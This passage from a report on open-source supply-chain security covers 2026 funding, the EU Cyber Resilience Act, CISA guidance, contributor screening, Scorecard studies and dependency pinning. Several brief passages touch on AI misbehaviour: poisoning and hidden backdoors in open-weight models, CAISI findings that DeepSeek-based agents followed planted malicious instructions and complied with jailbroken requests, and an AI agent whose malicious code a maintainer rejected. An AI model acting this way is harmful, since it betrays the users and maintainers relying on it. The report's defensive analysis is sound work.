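Larger sums followed in 2026, though not all of them were a response to that year's attacks. On 17 March, a week before the first LiteLLM hijack, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April the Apache Software Foundation launched an initiative on responsible AI with a target of $10 million and an initial donation of $1.75 million, according to a list of announcements from Alpha-Omega.

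The Open Source Pledge, started by the software company Sentry, asks firms to pay maintainers directly, at $2,000 a year for each developer on staff. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu, who worked on the pledge, said it had raised $7.2 million in about two years. At the suggested rate, that equals the contributions of firms employing a combined average of about 1,800 developers, fewer than a single large technology company employs.

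The outages of November 2026 drew attention, but it is less clear whether they led to more funding. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes a Politico article that connected the outages to flaws found by AI, though the Associated Press reported that the US government and the affected companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation, told Politico, "We're running on fumes". Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, doubted that people would care enough to act.

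The totals are also small compared with the number of projects. If the Linux Foundation divided its $12.5 million equally among the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack, each would get about $1,090, enough for perhaps two days of a security consultant's time. Funders therefore have to either fund a few projects or pay for something that all the projects share.

Foundations' incomes are a poor guide to which projects are short of money. The ACM paper contrasts the Linux Foundation's income of $292 million in 2024 with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. But the Linux Foundation also runs large events and training programmes, and companies employ many of the people who work on Apache projects, so neither figure measures how much paid work the code receives.

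### Whether the money made software safer

Most funding announcements describe planned work rather than results. The clearest evidence of a result is PyPI's quarantine feature, which Fiedler built in 2024. In March 2026, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 73 minutes after the first report, while the harmful versions were being downloaded about 783 times a minute. At that rate, each hour the quarantine saved prevented about 47,000 downloads. PyPI's staff could have removed the package without the feature, so its benefit was only the time it saved, which nobody has measured. PyPI also used the feature to block the hijacked telnyx package.

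The upload-checking project has less to show so far. In October 2026, nine months after Anthropic's grant, PyPI still relied on an outside researcher's report to catch the second LiteLLM hijack. The grant runs for two years and the tools may not have been ready, so this doesn't show that the grant has failed. A fair test would be the share of malicious packages that PyPI blocks before anyone downloads them, measured before and after the tools come into use.

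Evidence about paying individual maintainers is weaker. Tidelift's 2024 survey found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift paid maintainers on condition that they followed such practices, so the result may show that people do what a contract requires. An unconditional donation might have no such effect. The survey also didn't measure whether paid maintainers' projects had fewer flaws or hijacks.

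People who see unpaid work as the root weakness can point to xz, whose maintainer had nobody to share the work with. More paid hours would also let projects clear backlogs like curl's. Even many accurate reports probably won't make software safer if nobody has time to act on them.

Having paid staff did not protect LiteLLM in October, and more salaries would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to revoke the leaked master key. curl's maintainers are overloaded even though some earn money from the project. Respondents to Tidelift's survey who wanted to quit cited other reasons more often than low pay.

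Paying maintainers probably helps most with accidental flaws and with the isolation that impostors exploit, because both get worse when maintainers lack time. It helps less against hijacked releases, where one forgotten credential can be enough. Funding the registry is probably a better defense against those, because a quarantine system on PyPI protects the users of every package there, including packages whose maintainers will never receive a grant.

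A company that wants to pay the maintainers it depends on also has to find out who they are. Miricioiu described firms that scanned their software to find out and got results with gaps. Some packages contain compiled copies of other projects that don't appear in any list of dependencies. It was also hard to tell which projects anyone still maintained, and a firm can't revive an abandoned project by sending money if nobody is there to receive it.

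## Laws and official guidance: how governments assess a project that is not a company

A firm that buys software can ask the seller how they made it, put security terms in the contract, and sue if the answers turn out to be false, but a firm that installs NumPy can do none of this. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its 2024 *Continued Progress Towards a Secure Open Source Ecosystem* that buying commercial software creates a purchaser-supplier relationship, while using open-source software directly does not. Even when a mature project publishes evidence of its security practices, users have to assess the project themselves and reassess it as it changes.

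A European Union law makes whoever sells a product responsible for the open-source code inside it. The US has no comparable law, but CISA advises federal agencies on how to judge open-source projects. Some American politicians want the government to consider which countries a project's contributors live in.

### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes almost every package described so far. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027. A person's duties under it depend on their role in getting the software to users.

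A manufacturer develops a product, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. According to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024), lawmakers added this category after talking to the open-source community. Someone who contributes code to a project that another person is responsible for has no duties.

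| | Manufacturer | Steward | Contributor, or maintainer who earns nothing from the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Meet security requirements, check components, fix flaws for at least five years in most cases | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities | None |
| Reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027, if it takes part in development | None |
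| Reporting severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027, if they affect systems it provides for development | None |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

The manufacturer's duties apply only to software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That includes charging for the software, charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, and giving the software away in order to sell other services through it. It also includes requiring users to hand over personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or its ability to work with other software.

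How a project pays for its development doesn't affect whether it counts as commercial. A project doesn't become commercial because a company lends it engineers or gives it money, or because it publishes regular releases. Non-profits are exempt if they spend everything left after costs on their non-profit aims.

Donations are trickier. A maintainer can accept them without intending to make a profit, but donations that exceed the cost of developing and providing the software may count as commercial. Much then depends on whether unpaid work is a cost. Suppose a maintainer receives €20,000 a year and spends €3,000 on servers, which leaves a surplus of €17,000. If they also work 500 hours and value each at €50, their costs come to €28,000 and there is no surplus. (These figures are illustrative.)

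Most of this detail comes from the regulation's recitals, the explanations that precede the legal articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties on their own. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance. According to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it covers contested questions, including some about open-source software, that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the regulation to look to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

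### NumPy, PyTorch and LiteLLM under the regulation

Nobody sells NumPy, so it has no manufacturer under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Companies that build it into their products also lend it staff, and under the Act's recitals that is enough to make it software intended for commercial use. It may therefore have a steward, and the likely candidate is NumFOCUS, the charity that handles its money and legal affairs. NumFOCUS would qualify only if it plays a main role in keeping NumPy viable. If the steering council does that instead, NumPy may have no steward, because a steward has to be a legal entity and the council is a group of people.

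A small library that one person maintains in their spare time has neither a manufacturer nor a steward unless an organisation supports it. xz Utils was in roughly this position when Lasse Collin ran it alone. The regulation fairly places no duties on such maintainers, but this leaves nobody responsible for a security policy at the projects most exposed to an impostor who gains trust over time.

PyTorch fits the steward category well. Its foundation hosts and governs it, and the recitals list both activities as examples of sustained support. The legal steward would probably be the Linux Foundation or one of its subsidiaries. Meta, Nvidia and other companies don't become PyTorch's manufacturers by lending it engineers, but each is the manufacturer of any product it sells that contains PyTorch.

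The same code can therefore fall into two categories. The foundation is likely to be the steward of the public version of vLLM, while Red Hat is the manufacturer of the builds it sells. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) warns that a substantial modification can trigger the regulation's duties, so a firm that reworks an open-source package and sells the result may become its manufacturer.

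LiteLLM is the hardest of these cases. BerriAI publishes the free package under its own name and earns money from a hosted service and a private enterprise release. If the free package exists to bring in paying customers, BerriAI looks like its manufacturer. But BerriAI could reply that it doesn't monetise the free package itself and is only its steward. The recitals partly support this reading, because they mention businesses that publish open-source software as possible stewards.

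The outcome matters a great deal to a start-up. A steward pays no fines, whereas a manufacturer can owe up to €15 million. The percentage limit takes over only above a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 0.025 = €600 million,

so for a company with a turnover of €5 million, the largest possible fine is three times its annual income. Authorities have to take a company's size into account when they set the amount, and they would be unlikely to fine a small firm anything close to that.

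Under the regulation, the small firm that summarises its customers' emails on its own machines has no duty to check vLLM or the software it depends on, because the firm sells no software. Nobody has to give the firm assurances about the copy of vLLM it downloaded for free. If it bought a finished product containing vLLM, the seller would have to handle flaws in all the components.

### What a manufacturer has to check

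From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" over the components they build in, including free ones that nobody has placed on the market. The recitals suggest four ways to do this, and a manufacturer should use one or more of them depending on the risk:

- check that the component's own manufacturer has complied, for instance by looking for the CE marking (the label that shows a product meets EU rules)
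- check that the component gets regular security updates
- look it up in public databases of vulnerabilities
- carry out further security tests

A CE marking won't help in assessing community-maintained projects, because their stewards are not allowed to use it. Checking for updates and known flaws is more useful. In the language-model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, 19.8% of the exact package versions specified had known flaws, which a search of a public database would have found.

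The same two checks would have missed the attacks described earlier. xz had frequent releases and a second maintainer when it shipped the backdoor, and no database listed a flaw in it until Freund reported the backdoor. LiteLLM had made 79 security fixes in one month that summer, so its update history would probably have impressed a reviewer just before the October attack.

Further tests might have detected the attacks, depending on which tests the manufacturer chose. In both LiteLLM attacks and the Ultralytics attack, the harmful package did not match the project's public source code, so comparing the package with the source would have exposed all three attacks. This comparison would have been harder with xz, because release archives for that kind of software normally contain files that are not in the repository.

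Checking by hand also takes too long, so manufacturers will have to automate most of it. At 30 minutes per component, checking a product with 200 components would take 100 hours. Checking the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack would take 5,754 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time, and many packages would have new versions before the reviewer finished.

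Manufacturers could also share the work of checking an open-source project. The regulation lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which an assessor checks a project against the security requirements and publishes the result. Users, manufacturers or public bodies could pay for the assessment, so the maintainers wouldn't have to. If 1,000 manufacturers each spent two hours checking NumPy, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, and none would look very closely. One assessor could check it much more thoroughly in 500 hours. An attestation would still go out of date with each release, and it would not detect a later hijack.

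A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component has to report it to the maintainers, fix it in its own product, and share any code it wrote for the fix, though the maintainers have no duty to accept the report or the code. This could be one of the regulation's most useful effects, because maintainers such as curl's already receive more reports than they can handle, and a report with a working patch takes less time to deal with. But the law can't ensure that the patches are good, and a cautious legal department may prefer to report everything its scanners find.

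### The reporting clock

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are known to be exploiting, and any severe incident. Severe incidents include any that has introduced, or could introduce, malicious code into the product, so a hijacked release clearly qualifies. The duty also covers products that were on sale before that date.

A manufacturer sends its reports through a single online platform, which passes them to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

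The second LiteLLM attack came less than six weeks after these rules took effect. BerriAI's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. If BerriAI is a manufacturer under the regulation, it had until about 13:00 the next day to send the warning, until 24 October to send the notification, and until about 24 November to send the final report. If it also counts as a small enterprise, the regulation exempts it from fines for missing the first deadline.

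The 24-hour warning could not have prevented many infections, because PyPI quarantined the package less than half an hour after BerriAI's staff heard about it. A report to the authorities is more likely to help find victims, which takes longer. CloudSEK published its list of affected organisations almost five months after the March attack, and a national response team with early information might have reached some of them sooner.

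These reporting rules work less well for community-maintained software. If attackers exploited a flaw in NumPy, every manufacturer whose product contained the flaw might have to report it separately, and ENISA could receive hundreds of reports about it. NumPy's maintainers would not have to report it, although they would be writing the fix. From December 2027, a steward that takes part in development will also have to report such flaws, which should give the authorities one well-informed report among the duplicates.

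### Whether a model file is software

The regulation defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". This definition fits some model files better than others. It covers pickle files, which are short programs, and the Python files that come with DeepSeek-R1 and other models. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them, and it is doubtful whether those are computer code. A publisher that moved from pickle to safetensors would make its model safer to load, but might also take the file outside the legal definition.

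A court could reject this reading, because the program is useless without the weights, which determine what it does. The Commission's July guidance covers when software falls within the regulation, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. However, guidance can't change the definition.

Many open-weight models would also be hard to classify as open source under the regulation, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that gives users all the rights to use, change and redistribute it. Llama 3.1's licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. A body that supported a model that did not qualify could not be its steward, because stewards support only free and open-source software.

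How the law classifies a model's weights matters less for finished products, because a company that sells an assistant with a model inside has to assess the security risks of the whole product. Someone who downloads the same model from Hugging Face has no such protection. The regulation also exempts repositories that only host files, so hosting the model does not by itself give Hugging Face any duties.

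### CISA's advice to federal agencies

CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices* on 30 July 2026, three days after the Commission's guidance. Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed and President Trump later amended through Executive Order 14306, required CISA to issue recommendations. The guide advises federal agencies on how to be responsible users of software that no company sells them. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes the guide's starting premise that open-source software "is no more or less risky than other software". The difference is that agencies can examine the code instead of relying on what a vendor tells them.

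*CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA wants agencies to have a formal review and approval process before they adopt any open-source software. *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software*, a summary of the guide, describes a possible process in which an agency's chief information officer approves a set of libraries in advance, automated tools help to verify packages, and the officer personally signs off on riskier components such as operating systems. Reviewers judge each project using CISA's C4 framework, which covers its codebase, community, conduct and configuration.

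CISA had outlined an earlier framework in 2024, with slightly different categories. The table sets its examples beside those reported for C4.

| Subject | 2024 framework | C4 framework (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code | **Product:** known vulnerabilities, out-of-date dependencies | **Codebase:** date of the last change, number of vulnerabilities, out-of-date dependencies |
| The people | **Project:** number of active contributors, unexpected changes in who owns an account | **Community:** how robust it is, and whether a foundation or a company runs the project |
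| Account security | **Protections:** two-factor authentication for developers | |
| How the project works | **Policies:** code review, a process for reporting flaws | **Conduct:** a process for reporting flaws, whether leaders follow their own code of conduct |
| Default settings | | **Configuration:** secure defaults, guides for sensitive environments |

Assessments are better when they cover configuration. The CVE record for Ray's job-submission problem is marked "disputed" because Ray's makers say the behaviour is by design. An agency that ignored disputed records could have missed the problem, but would have found it by checking whether the default settings were secure.

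If CISA has dropped the questions about account security, that choice is harder to defend after a year in which attackers repeatedly used stolen credentials. Still, a yes-or-no question about two-factor authentication would not have helped prevent the October attack on LiteLLM, because the owner whose token the attacker stole used two-factor authentication.

Some of the other questions can give misleading answers. A count of vulnerabilities would make TensorFlow look far worse than scikit-learn, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. xz would have scored better on community after Jia Tan joined, because it had gained an active second maintainer and more frequent releases. The question about foundations and companies is useful for finding whom to contact, but the evidence so far doesn't show that either kind of project is safer.

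C4 therefore seems best suited to rejecting neglected projects, which is worth doing. An agency that used it would avoid a library that nobody had updated for three years and had no way to receive reports of flaws. The framework is much weaker against an attacker who makes a project look healthy or hijacks a healthy one.

CISA is also paying for a tool called Hipcheck to automate such measurements, since few agencies could make them by hand for every component.

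### Patching without a vendor

Vendors of commercial software fix its flaws and customers install the fixes, but customers using open-source software may have to do both. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA wants agencies to apply patches as soon as practical and be ready to contribute a fix when a project has not released one. Agencies should replace a project that reaches the end of its support or leaves security problems unresolved.

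This is good advice for an agency with programmers who know the code. Many agencies don't have them, and a hurried repair by an outsider can introduce a new flaw. An agency that fixes its own copy also has to reapply the change to every later release until the maintainers accept it. Replacing a library that does a simple job may be cheaper. Replacing PyTorch would mean rewriting most of an agency's machine-learning code, so the agency would do better to pay a company that supports PyTorch or employ somebody who works on it.

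Patching quickly also conflicts with cooldowns, the waiting periods that help keep out hijacked releases. A sensible approach is to install fixes for exploited flaws as soon as their origin has been checked, and to hold all other updates until the cooldown ends.

CISA encourages agencies to publish their own code and send improvements back to the projects they use. Doing so would help with the shortage of maintainers' time and give agencies a working relationship with the people who write the software. For most community projects, this is the closest available substitute for a relationship with a supplier.

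### Why CISA treats open-weight models differently

CISA argues for open-source software because users can inspect it, but most open-weight models don't allow this. A publisher can release a model under an open-source licence without publishing the training data or explaining the training process. Agencies therefore can't establish where such a model came from or whether anyone tampered with it. CISA advises them to treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and to apply stricter risk controls.

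By this standard, most popular "open" models are not open source, including Meta's Llama models and the main Chinese ones. Models such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which is released with its training data, come much closer. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open-source software, praised the guide, particularly its warning about running unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

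The label "proprietary" makes open-weight models sound slightly better than they are, however. Proprietary software usually comes with a contract, and the customer can demand answers from the supplier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model cannot inspect how it was made, which is the main weakness of closed software, and cannot hold anyone to a promise about it, which is the main weakness of free software.

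Access to the training data would also help less than CISA's reasoning implies. The poisoning experiments showed that harmful documents can be a tiny share of the data and look like normal writing. An agency with the full dataset could confirm what went into a model but would be unlikely to find the harmful documents. Published data is more useful after somebody discovers a backdoor, because investigators can then search it for the trigger.

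### Judging contributors by their country

In late 2025, Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the National Cyber Director urging the government to track foreign influence on the open-source software it uses. His examples included xz and fast-glob, a small JavaScript library for finding files. Many US military systems use fast-glob. Its only maintainer is a developer in Russia who works for the internet company Yandex, though nobody had found anything malicious in the library.

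Cotton's argument about coercion is reasonable, because an honest maintainer can still live under a government that can threaten them, their family or their employer. Chinese companies are also legally required to report newly discovered software flaws to their government within 48 hours, which could give its intelligence services time to use the flaws before anyone repairs them. An American agency that depends on a single person in Moscow faces a risk it would not face if that person lived in Ottawa, and it should know about that risk.

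The argument is much weaker against impostors, who can choose where they appear to live. Let a be the share of honest contributors who appear to come from a listed country, and b the share of attackers who do. Learning that a contributor appears to come from there multiplies the odds that they are an attacker by

b ÷ a.

Suppose a is 10%. If attackers did not hide where they live and b was 60%, the odds would rise sixfold. But if attackers usually claimed to live somewhere else and b was 5%, the odds would halve, and an apparently Russian contributor would be safer than average. Screening encourages attackers to hide where they live, which lowers b.

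Even the sixfold increase wouldn't identify many attackers. If 1 contributor in 100,000 is malicious, six times those odds is about 1 in 17,000, so a project would turn away some 17,000 honest people for each attacker. (All these values are illustrative.)

Critics of screening say that projects should judge conduct instead, because a harmful change is harmful whoever wrote it. Reviewers can apply this test to a coerced maintainer, an impostor or an AI agent. The maintainer who stopped Mythos 5 recognised the code as malicious and didn't need to know who had sent it. Conduct isn't a perfect guide either, since Jia Tan behaved well for two years. But the signs that could have exposed the xz backdoor were all in what was done in the project, such as adding unexplained test files and publishing a release archive that didn't match the repository.

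In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging library, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly told them about the flaw. The episode supports Cotton's concern about Chinese reporting rules, but it also shows that open-source projects could lose reports like this one if they stopped working with Chinese engineers.

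Sanctions have already forced one prominent project to treat developers differently because of their affiliations. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen Russian developers from the official list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. They did not accuse those developers of writing harmful code, and nobody has shown that the removals made Linux safer.

An agency can reasonably treat a maintainer's location as one reason to look more closely at a project that depends on a single person. For fast-glob, the agency could pin a version it has reviewed, read the changes before each upgrade, and help find a second maintainer in another country. All of these steps would also protect the agency if the maintainer had an accident or lost a publishing token.

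US procurement rules don't yet fill the gap. JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns* says that when Cotton wrote, officials were still drafting contract clauses on secure software development under a 2021 executive order. Those clauses would bind suppliers, so they would reach a volunteer library only through a company that sold something containing it.

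The EU is taking an inventory of components rather than people. Its authorities can ask manufacturers for SBOMs to work out which open-source packages the Union depends on. The regulation also lets member states restrict products or suppliers because of "non-technical factors", which leaves room for judgments about origin, and importers must alert the authorities if such factors suggest a significant risk. These powers apply to products and suppliers, but a free library that nobody has placed on the market has no supplier or importer.

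### How officials judge Chinese models

Governments have mostly judged Chinese models by their origin, though the models pose two separate risks. When Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, the main concern was that an app would send data to a company subject to Chinese law. That concern largely disappears if an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines without an internet connection, but the model itself could still behave badly.

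In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It also repeated more Chinese government narratives than the American models did.

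These are serious weaknesses for anyone planning to let the model act on its own, and an agency could discover them without knowing who made it. They don't show that anybody planted a backdoor, because weak safety training would be enough to explain them. The models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current Chinese models. CAISI chose which models to test by country, but it judged them by what they did, which is fairer and more informative than judging them by origin.

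CISA's rule about training data doesn't distinguish between countries, so a Chinese model and an American one would get the same stricter treatment if their makers kept the data secret. This seems right for hidden backdoors, because tests can't rule them out in either model. An agency might still reasonably trust a domestic company more because it can take that company to court, but that advantage is smaller if the agency downloaded the model for free and has no contract.

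Banning Chinese models would also have a practical drawback. When commercial models refused to help investigate the July intrusion, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Whether any of these rules has worked

There is no evidence yet that any of these rules has reduced flaws, hijacks or the harm they cause. The EU's reporting duty has been in force for 12 weeks, and its requirements for components and stewards take effect in a year. CISA's guide is four months old, and agencies can ignore it. Nobody appears to have compared projects that screen contributors by country with similar ones that don't.

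The reporting duty is likely to produce evidence first, because the Commission must assess by September 2028 how well the platform works but has until December 2030 to review the whole regulation. A rise in the number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean more attacks or just more companies that know about the rule.

The dates in the reports could be much more useful, because most studies of patch times have lacked the date when someone first learned of a flaw. The reporting deadlines will give ENISA a good estimate of when each manufacturer learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw and when it had a fix or mitigation. Once stewards start reporting in December 2027, researchers with access to those dates could compare how quickly companies and foundations respond to flaws of similar severity. The reports still won't cover libraries that have neither a manufacturer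 nor a steward, because their maintainers have no duty to report.

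## How firms vet open-source projects, and whether the checks work

Purchasing departments usually vet a software supplier with a questionnaire that asks how it screens its staff, how it tests its code and how soon it would report a break-in. In January 2022 a large company sent such a form to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, and asked for a reply within 24 hours. The questions were about Log4Shell, a flaw in a library that curl doesn't include. The company had never paid for curl, and Stenberg offered to answer once it had bought a support contract.

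Even a willing maintainer couldn't answer many of these questions. A volunteer project has no employees to screen, and the person who fills in the form can't make promises for the other maintainers. Firms therefore examine a project's public record, control what they install from it, or pay an intermediary to deal with it.

### What firms use instead

| Method | What it measures | What the firm infers |
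| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated score | Settings, files and recent activity in the public repository | The developers work carefully |
| Baseline list of practices | Which practices the project follows, often by its own account | The project would handle a reported flaw well |
| SBOM | Names and versions of the components a tool could detect | Which known flaws and hijacked releases affect the firm |
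| SBOM for AI | What a publisher declares about a model and its training data | Where the model came from |
| Internal mirror | Which files the firm has let in | Somebody checked them |
| Paid support | What a contract promises | Fixes will arrive |
| Staff who contribute to the project | What those employees see of its daily work | The people running it are competent and honest |

The closest substitute for a questionnaire is a baseline list of security practices, which a project answers once for everybody. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a badge scheme with passing, silver and gold levels, and maintainers mostly assess their own projects. A firm can check some of the answers against the repository but has to take others on trust.

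SBOMs are most useful after something has gone wrong. In March, a firm with an SBOM for every build could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 instead of reading thousands of build logs. It would have needed to generate each SBOM during the build, because one made the next morning would have listed whatever version pip installed by then. SBOMs also miss copied code and many libraries that come with the operating system, such as xz.

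The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A tool can compute the checksum of a weights file, but it can't work out from the weights what data trained the model. The publisher has to supply that information, and the buyer usually has no way to verify it.

The protection offered by an internal mirror, a firm's own copy of the packages it uses, depends on the rule for letting files in. A mirror that fetches any new release a developer requests will pass on a hijacked one, and may keep serving it after PyPI has quarantined the original.

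Firms that pay for support can get security fixes sooner. On 6 October 2026 BerriAI completed a fix for a critical flaw that let anyone who could reach a LiteLLM gateway become its administrator. It sent the fix to paying customers through a private registry and published it on 27 October. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write that anyone can now use an AI model to work out from a public patch what flaw it repairs, so they assume that attacks begin when the patch comes out.

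Only installations with an enterprise licence had this flaw, so the delay did not harm free users. Future delays may, because LiteLLM has made the registry permanent and plans to send its most severe fixes there first. It is considering how to include free users.

Running two sets of releases also took up most of the release engineers' time for three weeks. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule during the same work on fixes for several older versions, and the October attacker exploited the relaxed rule. The pressure that weakened the release process therefore came partly from security work.

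An employee who contributes to a project can learn things that no outside check would reveal, for example that its only active maintainer is exhausted. But Lasse Collin worked with Jia Tan for two years, apparently without suspecting anything, so working closely with someone doesn't reliably expose an impostor.

### How Scorecard produces a number

The best-studied of these methods is Scorecard, a free tool that the OpenSSF introduced in November 2020. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), it runs 18 checks on a repository and scores each from 0 to 10. It then averages the scores, giving checks a weight of 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. If it can't find enough evidence for a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of the average.

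Suppose a project scores 10 for safe automated workflows (critical), 4 for code review (high) and 10 for having a licence (low). On those three checks alone its score would be

(10 × 10 + 7.5 × 4 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ (10 + 7.5 + 2.5) ≈ 7.8.

If the project had no GitHub workflows to examine, the first check would drop out and the score would be

(7.5 × 4 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ (7.5 + 2.5) = 5.5.

The second project reviews its code exactly as the first does, and has fewer workflows for an attacker to abuse.

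Many checks measure an easily detected proxy for what a buyer cares about. The security-policy check looks for a file called `SECURITY.md` but doesn't assess how maintainers respond to reports. The "Maintained" check counts recent code changes and activity on reported issues. An earlier study cited in the *Forecasting* paper found that 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on it. Many of those are presumably abandoned, but a small, working library that needs no changes gets the same score.

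Research code tends to get low Scorecard scores. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) scored 5,937 research software projects and found a median of 2.9, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. The researchers think the gap exists because research projects use measures such as code review and branch protection (rules about who can change the main code) less often, not just because Scorecard fails to detect them. This matters to machine-learning users because the code that comes with a new model is often research code.

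### Whether high scores go with fewer flaws

In an early test, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that npm and PyPI packages with higher overall security scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what one would expect. The study used five statistical models to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in a package. Four used the package's scores for 15 individual security practices, and the fifth used its overall score.

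The models also predicted vulnerability counts poorly, explaining only 9–12% of the variation between packages.

Careful practices are unlikely to cause flaws. A better explanation is that popular projects adopt more of these practices and also attract more people who look for flaws. In the terms of the formula given earlier for recorded flaws, R = L × d × s × r, suppose a high-scoring project has half as many flaws per line (d) as a low-scoring one of the same size, but outsiders find four times the share of them (s). It will then have

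0.5 × 4 = 2

times as many on record. Timing could produce the same pattern, because a project may tighten its practices after a run of bad reports, and the old reports stay in the database.

Two members of the same team later tried to correct for this in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025). They attributed the earlier result partly to its small sample of 2,422 packages. They collected data on 146,000 npm packages and controlled for each one's age, size, downloads, number of direct dependencies and developer contributions. They also used propensity score matching, which compares packages that have similar characteristics but differ in the practice or score under study.

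This time, projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies faster, and the matched comparison supported both findings. The evidence was mixed on whether they also replaced dependencies with known flaws sooner. A simple regression linked higher scores to faster replacement, but the matched comparison suggested that the projects' other characteristics were responsible. Only about 22,000 packages had data on replacement times.

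The 2025 study is better, but the two studies measured different things. The 2022 study counted vulnerabilities reported in a package, while the 2025 study counted those still open in a project and its dependencies. A team can reduce the second count by updating often, even if its own code is no better than anyone else's, so both results could be right.

Matching also can't correct for unmeasured factors, such as how hard people have searched each project for flaws. One of Scorecard's checks is for unfixed vulnerabilities, so using an overall score that includes this check to predict vulnerabilities is partly circular.

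The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. In a sample of 146,000, a correlation of just 0.01 would be

0.01 × √146,000 ≈ 3.8

standard errors from zero, enough to pass the usual tests of statistical significance. It would explain a hundredth of 1% of the variation. A large study can thus establish that scores and flaws are related without showing that a buyer should prefer a project with a 7 to one with a 6.

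Scorecard is weakest on the checks most relevant to hijacking. Its results were inconclusive on signed releases for 97.7% of the npm repositories, on automated publishing for 97.4%, and on dangerous workflows for 73.2%. The dangerous-workflow check looks for mistakes like the one that let an attacker into Ultralytics' pipeline. Neither study tested whether low-scoring projects are hijacked more often, and hijacks of established packages are probably too rare for a simple test.

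A low score therefore justifies a closer look at a project, but the evidence doesn't support using a fixed score as a pass mark.

### How many users check anything

A firm can vet a project thoroughly and still run a version it never checked. PyPI's estimate of unpinned LiteLLM installs and the study of flagged models by Nguyen and colleagues both suggest that people often don't check that the version they run is the one they approved, though neither gives the share of firms that vet their software.

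### Pinning with checksums

A tool such as `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes` chooses a version of every direct and transitive dependency and records it in a lock file with the checksum of each file. When another machine installs the application, the installer recomputes each checksum and stops if one doesn't match. The common command `pip freeze` isn't enough for this check, because it records versions without checksums.

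Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. The same precaution applies to the tools in a release pipeline. If LiteLLM's pipeline had referred to Trivy by a commit hash (a checksum for one exact state of the code), it would have kept running the clean version, because the attackers could move Trivy's version tags but couldn't change what a hash refers to.

However, a lock file can also lock in malware. A developer who updated the file during an attack would have recorded the malware's checksum, and every later install would have accepted the malware because the checksum matched. Pinning postpones the decision about when to trust a new release, and a cooldown is one way to make that decision.

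### A three-day wait, tested on past attacks

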